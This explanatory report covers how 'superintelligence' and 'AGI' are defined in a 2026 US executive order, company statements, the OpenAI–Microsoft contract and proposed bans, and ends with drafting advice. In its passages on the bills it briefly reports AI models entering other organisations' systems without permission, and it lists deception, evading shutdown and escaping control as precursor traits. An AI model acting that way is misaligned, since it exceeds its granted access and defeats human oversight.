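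*Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, asks who the term is mandatory for. The SEC can generally tell its own staff what to write in official documents. Forcing companies to adopt the president's opinion of a technology would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

The SEC has several ways to press companies without a formal rule. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), it could use its power to define terms and treat a rival term as misleading, or have its staff write to companies asking why they have not switched terms. A binding requirement would probably need a full rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis.

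Arguing that "AI" misleads investors would be awkward, because the president's own order gives the two terms the same meaning. Another obstacle is a 2015 appeals court ruling, mentioned by 72news.ru, that the SEC could not make companies use particular wording. This is presumably the "conflict minerals" case, in which the SEC wanted manufacturers to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC's investment management division, doubts that the agency could enforce the term even with all its tools.

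By early December the SEC had apparently proposed no rule. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, a Tamil report from just after the post, found no proposal or public statement and noted that the September order does not bind independent regulators such as the SEC. The agency still uses the term, and on 3 December it published a statement by its chief accountant on the responsible use of "Super Intelligence" in financial reporting, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The statement was not necessarily a response to the president, since Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026) shows the SEC using the phrase for an event on 9 November, almost three weeks before his post.

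A mandatory term would also make it harder for the SEC to stop companies from exaggerating. In March 2024 it fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. If every company had to write "Super Intelligence", investors could no longer tell which ones were claiming to have an extraordinary machine and which were only following the rule.

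### What four companies mean by "superintelligence"

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He promised each user a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. The Irish Times' *Big Tech's spend on generative AI still a staggering shot* (2025) found the idea too vague to tell what form the service would take or how Meta would make money from it. The service Zuckerberg described is an assistant, so it would augment its users without making them superintelligent.

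Microsoft's phrase "humanist superintelligence" comes from a November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business. He described very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits, and he expected it to tend to specialise in fields such as medicine. A system confined to medicine could at most be what Bostrom called a domain-specific superintelligence. By calling the AI "humanist", Suleyman promises that it will be controlled but claims nothing more about its ability.

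Microsoft does have some evidence for the medical part. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, from June 2025, it reported that its software correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while a group of practising doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, which nearly all doctors do in practice.

OpenAI's statements have shifted from AGI to superintelligence. Its 2018 charter is about AGI. *Governance of Superintelligence*, published by Altman and two colleagues in May 2023, described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and said it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, and by June he was calling OpenAI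 a superintelligence research company. In September 2026 OpenAI announced the "AGI era", a claim to have achieved AGI but not superintelligence. Of the four companies, OpenAI has come closest to naming a group against which superintelligence would be compared.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. The announcement did not define superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described a system like a very able student, who can learn any job but doesn't yet know how to do them all. That is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than to Bostrom's, and such a system might at first fail most of the tests in this field.

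| Company and phrase | Who or what? | How many kinds of task? | Compared with whom? | Shown by what? | Goal, product or achievement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, "personal superintelligence" | An assistant for each user | Whatever the user wants to do | Nobody named | No test given | A goal in 2025; since then also a slogan for a product |
| Microsoft, "humanist superintelligence" | AI systems under human control | Mostly one field at a time | Experts in that field | One trial on written medical cases | A goal |
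| OpenAI, "superintelligence" | Future AI systems | Most fields | Experts and the largest corporations | No test given | A goal |
| Safe Superintelligence | A machine that can learn any job | Potentially all | Nobody named | No test given | A goal, and the only planned product |

None of the four phrases is a claim that the company has already built a superintelligence. This is easy to forget when the word is part of a team's or company's name, because the goal then appears in routine documents such as invoices. For example, "Our partner is Safe Superintelligence" would only identify a supplier.

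### Who used the word on the autumn 2026 earnings calls

About a month after the order, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their third-quarter earnings calls. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports this, citing CNBC, and stresses that describing an ambition is different from showing that one has achieved it.

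Microsoft's position makes some sense. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, could use "AI" for the products that earn money now, while Suleyman kept "superintelligence" for what his team hopes to build. Investors learn more when the two have separate names.

SpaceX changed the name of its AI division from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI and now reports a business segment called "Super Intelligence (SI)". Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips* reports that the segment took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the satellite internet service Starlink. The segment runs the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity, so "Super Intelligence" sales include revenue from a customer who rents processors to train a model for reading invoices.

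Asianet Newsable's *MAG 7 Voices* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying at an event in Washington in October that a $1 billion investment was "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists". The money was for research, quantum computing, healthcare and energy security over five years. The capital letters and the setting both suggest that Huang was using the term in the government's sense, to mean AI.

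### Why the word spread

A charitable explanation is that people in the industry say "superintelligence" because they expect greater advances. The Irish Times was worried about hype in 2025, but thought Zuckerberg's language reflected a wider belief that the technology was about to become much more useful. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a result that Lean's community certified in November 2026, so AI companies have better grounds for talking about superintelligence than they had in 2025. And if "AGI" now describes a system that is nearly here, the more distant goal needs another name.

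The other explanation is that companies use the word to raise money and improve their image. Building these systems is extremely expensive, and a word that suggests an unlimited prize may help attract investors. Safe Superintelligence reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product on sale. The name explains at most part of that valuation, because investors were also paying for Sutskever's record as a scientist.

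Using the word "superintelligence" does not always win over investors. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell by around a tenth after Zuckerberg defended higher spending as necessary for personal superintelligence, and City AM's *Investors reward AI returns, punish spending spree* described investors as unconvinced. A $15 billion tax charge had also cut that quarter's profit by 83%, so the fall was not simply a reaction to his plans.

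The US government's use of the term is usually explained as an attempt to improve AI's image. Hindustan Times describes the order this way and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo adds that Trump's family has invested heavily in the industry. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", which gives executives who want something from Washington a reason to comply. According to 72news.ru, the term is more likely to become a test of loyalty than a legal requirement.

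The dates help separate these explanations. Meta, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence all named superintelligence as a goal more than a year before the order, so politics in Washington can't be the reason. Zuckerberg and Musk started using the word for AI in general a month after the order, and the technology had not changed enough in that month to explain the switch. Alphabet also has frontier models, but its chief executive saw no need to change terms. Belief in the technology, and perhaps the need for money, can explain why companies named superintelligence as a goal, but using the word as a synonym for "AI" looks mostly political.

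### Does the label change what people believe?

The renaming matters partly because a system's name can affect how people judge it. *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested terms that researchers and journalists often use interchangeably. Participants saw different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", for systems that make or support decisions. In the first study, with 397 people, the term affected which properties they attributed to a system, including how complex they thought it was. In the second, with 622 people, it affected how they evaluated systems in use, including how much they trusted them.

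A survey that finds low trust in "algorithms" and another that finds high trust in "AI" may differ only because of the wording. The same problem will affect comparisons between polls taken before and after September 2026. If support rises when a pollster switches from "AI" to "super intelligence", the new wording alone may explain the rise.

The label "AI" can also put people off. *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2024) compared descriptions of products and services that mentioned AI with descriptions that did not. Mentioning AI made people less willing to buy, largely because they felt less trust, and the effect was stronger for risky purchases. This gives sellers a reason to look for another word. It doesn't show that "super intelligence" would sell better, and that term might frighten customers who have read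 about the dangers of superhuman machines.

A description can also affect people's experience of a system after they have used it. In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none, and then let them talk to it. The chatbot worked the same way whatever people had been told. Of those told it was caring, 88% came away believing it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People seem readier to accept a flattering description than a hostile one, which would help anyone who wants to call software "super".

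None of these experiments tested the word "superintelligence", so its effect is unknown. Tom's Guide raises the concern that the word implies a chatbot knows better than its user, who may then check its answers less carefully. This is plausible, because people often follow software that is wrong. An employer could test it cheaply by giving 200 staff the same report with ten planted errors, telling half that "an AI system" wrote it and half that "a superintelligence" did. If the second group found fewer errors, that would suggest the word makes staff check less carefully.

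### Reading one sentence

In autumn 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quoted Zuckerberg as saying, "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone." Muse is the name of both Meta's AI assistant and the models behind it. A reader can interpret a statement like this in four steps.

1. Check the speaker and the date. In a US executive branch document written after 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" means AI, and no further reading is necessary. Zuckerberg doesn't work for the government, but he had started to use its vocabulary, so the government's meaning is possible here.
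2. Replace the word with "AI". "Muse is how we bring personal AI to everyone" makes perfect sense and describes a product that exists. If the original means more than this, the extra meaning needs evidence.
3. Decide whether the sentence states a goal, describes a product or claims an achievement. "Is how we bring" is in the present tense and sounds like a delivery already under way. It would be equally true of a first step towards something that may never arrive, so the sentence can pass for an achievement while committing Meta only to a goal.
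4. Ask the four questions. The intelligent thing is presumably Muse, since the user is only receiving help. The sentence gives no range of tasks, no comparison group and no evidence.

It also helps to know what the speaker wanted at the time. When Meta published the sentence, it was selling $25 billion of ordinary shares as part of a plan to raise nearly $100 billion. That doesn't make the sentence false, but its most important readers were people deciding whether to buy the shares.

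A journalist could fairly report Meta's statement as "Meta is offering its AI assistant, Muse, to everyone and hopes it will become superintelligent". An investor could ask Zuckerberg which tasks Muse already does better than the best human experts, and who outside Meta has checked this.

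## Writing the terms into a contract, a law or a board paper

Little happens if Zuckerberg never explains what "personal superintelligence" means. But if a contract ends a licence when a system becomes AGI, or a law imprisons people for building a superintelligence, somebody has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. OpenAI and Microsoft had an AGI clause like this in their contract for almost seven years and removed it before anyone used it.

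### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", mainly to its new investor, Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does, in terms of economically valuable work.

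A charter only states an aim, so it can be vague about which work counts and how good it must be, but the same words in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft determined who owned what. OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, so the company with the most to gain from a declaration also decided whether to make it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable, given the vague wording and the sums at stake. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarises a Wired article about an unpublished OpenAI paper on AGI that threatened to complicate the companies' negotiations.

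The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a financial test that a 2023 agreement reportedly added to the requirement that AGI outperform humans. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft's rights looked safe for years.

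Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a highly intelligent system would fail the test if its owner gave it away. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their return before they lost their rights. It was also less objective than it looked, because a system's "ability" to earn $100 billion is a forecast rather than a record of earnings, and the two companies could have disagreed about that too.

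Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This dealt with the worst fault in the clause, though Microsoft did not explain in the announcement who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. Under the new terms, less also depended on the panel's verdict. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026.

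| Right or payment | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
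| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI.

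The immediate reason for the amendment seems to have been commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud service and that Microsoft thought this might breach the contract. The amendment therefore doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable, but when the companies rewrote it, they chose calendar dates and a sum of money, which any court can check.

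In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. A year earlier, the same opinion from OpenAI's board could have put Microsoft's exclusive rights in doubt, but by the time Brockman spoke the terms had changed, and nothing in the published version depended on such an opinion.

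### Two wordings of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A statement from Sanders's office the same day described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The summary's wording would ban a machine exactly as capable as a person, but the statement's wording would not.

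The sponsors published a different wording on 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493. Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". An AI also qualifies if it is able to "destroy or disempower humanity", for example by overthrowing the federal government.

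The choice of words matters because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and the government could force companies to dissolve. The bill's summary calls forced dissolution the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the 3 September wording. OpenAI released it that day, and Brockman said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary does not specify which humans a system has to match. If it means typical adults, the wording probably covers Astra, which does better than most people at a wide variety of tasks. "A broad range" need not mean even half of all domains. The phrase about easy modification makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that Astra is excluded, because changing its memory settings was enough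 to give it an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

A bill meant to stop a future superintelligence could therefore have outlawed a product on the day it went on sale. Some supporters of a ban might welcome that, but the bill would then be banning AGI rather than superintelligence.

The 23 September wording is narrower because it requires a system to exceed humans, and to do so in most domains. Whether it covers Astra, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, depends on the list of domains and the comparison group, and the press release specifies neither. If the domains are university subjects and the humans are typical adults, Astra would exceed them in most subjects. If the domains are occupations, Epoch AI's trial suggests that it would not. If they are the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, the best published evidence is for GPT-5, which matched an educated adult in two and fell short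 in the other eight. If the comparison group is the best experts in each field, Astra would probably not meet the definition on any sensible list of domains.

The newer wording still sets a lower standard than most definitions of superintelligence. A machine slightly better than ordinary adults in six domains out of ten would meet that standard but fall far short of Bostrom's definition. Copying Bostrom's words into the bill would fix the terminology, but the ban might then apply too late, because a system could be very dangerous long before it was that capable.

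This is presumably why the definition also covers systems that could disempower humanity. That part is a direct test of danger and does not require general ability. A narrow program for designing viruses might be able to "destroy" humanity if somebody used it for that purpose. In the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction, which would seem to exclude a program that only designs viruses. The same report leaves out "across most domains", and without those words a chess engine arguably exceeds human cognitive ability. Anyone who has to comply with a law should therefore work from its text, not from a news report or press release.

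Astra almost certainly could not overthrow a government, but this is hard to prove because nobody can safely test it directly. Testers would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers or avoiding shutdown, and then argue about whether those abilities together would be enough.

The bill would separately ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this ban is the part most likely to affect current models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from HK01, adds evading shutdown orders and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. In tests during 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations'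 systems without permission. A regulator might therefore ban a frontier model for its precursor characteristics even while agreeing that the model is nowhere near superintelligence.

The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. That would be a good time to state which humans they mean. Democrats won control of both houses in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a ban to be a priority from the first day of the new session.

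### Other bills and public statements

In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill, quotes the Statement's demand for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Statement does not specify who would decide when either condition is met, which is acceptable in a petition but would make the prohibition impossible for a court to apply.

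Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took another approach in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill describes systems that can operate alone for long periods, match or exceed human thinking across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. Congress Docket, another bill-summary site, uses "superhuman" instead of "match or exceed", which is a much higher standard.

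| Text | How good must the system be? | Over how many kinds of task? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all | Nothing directly; it calls for a ban |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | As good as humans, and able to work alone for long periods | Most | Testing and advice to Congress |
| Ban Act, 3 September | As good as humans | A broad range | A ban, with prison sentences |
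| Ban Act, 23 September | Better than humans | Most | A ban, with prison sentences |

The loosest definition in the table carries the harshest penalty, while the strictest is in a text that is not legally binding. The reverse would make more sense. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate can use a low threshold because it uses the term mainly to direct research. Its testing programme has to help Congress judge whether systems could reach superintelligence. Testing a system that turns out to be harmless would waste some time, but it would not lead to a prison sentence.

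AGI appears in US defence legislation as a subject for planning. The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), sponsored by Senator Mike Rounds, would require the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee could start with a rough idea of AGI because no right or penalty depends on when a system reaches it. A contract that borrowed the term from the committee's name would still lack a threshold for deciding when a system counts as AGI.

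Britain has its own proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

### Alternatives to naming a level of intelligence

Many legal texts can avoid the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". One alternative is to set a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model. The House version of the Ban Act would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, so it knows by then whether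 the rule applies.

A computing threshold is a weak test of what a model can do because it measures only the computing used to train it. AlphaFold needed far less computing than a frontier chatbot and still outperforms every scientist at its task. Programs also become more efficient. If they improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss systems it was meant to catch. It also treats one copy of a model the same as a team of 1,000 copies, because it doesn't count the computing used to run them.

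Legislators therefore have to decide who may change the number. Under the House bill, the head of a new AI department would adjust it every year. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Annual adjustment keeps up with the technology better, while a vote in Congress makes it harder for a single official to extend or weaken the law.

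A list of dangerous capabilities, like the Ban Act's precursor characteristics, is closer to what legislators worry about. A rule against helping to design biological weapons makes sense whether the system is narrow, general or superintelligent. But a list leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and broad items can cover harmless systems. An item on deceiving humans, for example, could cover a poker program that bluffs. It is also much easier to prove by testing that a system has a capability than that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a new tool may reveal something the testers missed.

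The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" rather than AGI. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This test of breadth covers ordinary chatbots as well as frontier models, without requiring lawyers to argue about whether any of them is AGI. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which adds further duties.

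This definition is probably the most useful of the three alternatives for a company that wants to know which of its suppliers' products need broad testing. However, "significant" and "competently" are matters of judgement, and breadth by itself indicates little about danger. The definition also leaves out models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, so it could exclude a superintelligence during its most dangerous months.

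None of these alternatives would be enough for an agreement about superintelligence itself. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent such systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a limit has to be measurable, because otherwise each company could decide for itself that its newest model was below it.

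### A drafting procedure

A drafter who does need one of the terms can work through five steps.

1. Write down what will happen when a system meets the definition. If the result is only a meeting, a rough threshold will do. If the result is a prison sentence or the loss of a licence, each party should be able to predict the answer before acting.
2. Answer the four questions in the text itself. Specify whether copies, tools and users count as part of the system, list the kinds of task, describe the comparison group and the tools it may use, and state what test result is enough.
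3. Name who certifies the result, who can ask for a decision, and how long it may take. DAF-AGI's audit asks what the person who decides stands to gain, and the old OpenAI clause shows why.
4. Set a date for revising the definition, and state what applies if the parties can't agree on a revision. A final date is useful too. Microsoft's research rights would have ended in 2030 even if the expert panel had never met.
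5. Try the definition on real systems, including some that it ought to leave out.

The last step is the easiest to skip, but it takes only an afternoon. If Sanders and Casar had done it, they would have seen that their first summary might cover a product already on sale.

### A sample clause and five test cases

Suppose a hospital group buys AI services and wants to decide for itself before the supplier introduces a superintelligent system. A first draft of the contract clause might read as follows:

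> 1. The Supplier will not introduce a Superintelligent System into the Services without the Customer's written consent.
> 2. "Superintelligent System" means software that outperforms the Comparison Group in at least 18 of the 20 kinds of task in Schedule A. These must include every kind the Schedule marks as essential, and the lead in each must be at least as large as the Schedule requires.
> 3. Programs that work together, and any software they use, count as one system. People are not part of a system and may not help it during a test.
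> 4. The "Comparison Group" for each kind of task is a team of five people with at least ten years' experience of it. They may use the tools their profession commonly used on 1 January 2027.
> 5. [Named testing body], in which neither party has a financial interest, decides whether a system meets clause 2. Either party may request a test before the Supplier introduces a new system. The testing body will report within 90 days, and the Supplier will wait for its report.
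> 6. The parties will review Schedule A every January. The existing Schedule applies until they agree on a change.
> 7. A government's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI does not affect this definition.

Schedule A would contain very different tasks, such as diagnosing an illness, planning a budget, settling a complaint and learning a new procedure. Planning and learning are marked as essential, so a system that lacks either can't qualify. Clause 7 deals with Executive Order 14434, under which the hospital's invoice reader already counts as "Super Intelligence".

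| Case | Does it meet clause 2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | No | It could win at most one kind of task, and only if the Schedule included chess |
| AlphaFold | No | It predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else in the Schedule |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Almost certainly not | It is excellent at many scientific tasks but falls short of an ordinary employee at much real work |
| A team of 1,000 AI agents | Possibly | The testing body has to test the whole team as one system |
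| A radiologist using AI | No | The radiologist is not part of the system, and the software alone does one kind of task |

The chess engine and AlphaFold are easy to rule out because the clause requires breadth. Astra's result could change with its next version, so either party can ask for a new test. In the radiologist's case, the testing body would need results from the software working alone, which the Swedish mammography trial did not produce.

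The team of agents exposes a fault in the draft. Clause 3 stops the supplier from arguing that each agent is a separate system and that none of them qualifies, but it also means that 1,000 agents are compared with five people. A thousand human experts would probably beat five people at most things too, and nobody would call them a superintelligence. DeepMind's much larger comparison group avoids this problem, but no hospital could afford to assemble one.

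The hospital may still want to be asked before a team that capable starts work, so the threshold is reasonable even though the name is wrong. The simplest fix is to replace "Superintelligent System" with "Restricted System" throughout. The supplier would have the same duties but couldn't cite the contract as evidence that it has built a superintelligence.

Cost is another problem. A test of twenty kinds of task, with five experts for each, needs 100 experts. If each works for two days at £1,000 a day, the bill is £200,000 before anyone has marked the results. That price might be acceptable for a national health service but not for one clinic. A small customer would do better with a clause that requires the supplier to get the customer's consent before changing the model, giving it new powers to act without approval, or connecting it to new systems. The customer can check whether any of these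 changes has been made without measuring the model's intelligence.

### A definitions box for a board paper

A board paper doesn't need a testing body, but its readers should be able to tell what each term means and whether it applies to anything the company has. The example below is for an imaginary company that uses an invoice reader and a general office assistant. It includes "general-purpose AI" because the assistant is not narrow AI and does not meet the company's chosen definition of AGI.

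| Term | Meaning in this paper | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | AI that performs well only at one task or a small family of tasks | Our invoice reader |
| General-purpose AI | AI that handles many different kinds of task, well or badly | Our office assistant |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that at least matches a typical skilled adult across most kinds of thinking | Experts disagree about the best systems; we do not rely on any system being AGI |
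| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in almost all fields | None exists |
| "Super Intelligence" (SI) | The US executive branch's name for all AI | We use it only in quotations |
| Collective intelligence | The ability of a group, of people, machines or both, to solve problems together | Our sales forecast, which combines 40 estimates |
| Augmented intelligence | A person decides with a machine's help, and has the time, information and authority to reject its output | Our credit decisions; staff rejected 6% of recommendations last year |
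| "Better than people" | We always state the task, the people, their tools and the date of the test | See the test results in the appendix |
| Responsibility for this box | The company secretary approves any change | Next review: June 2027 |
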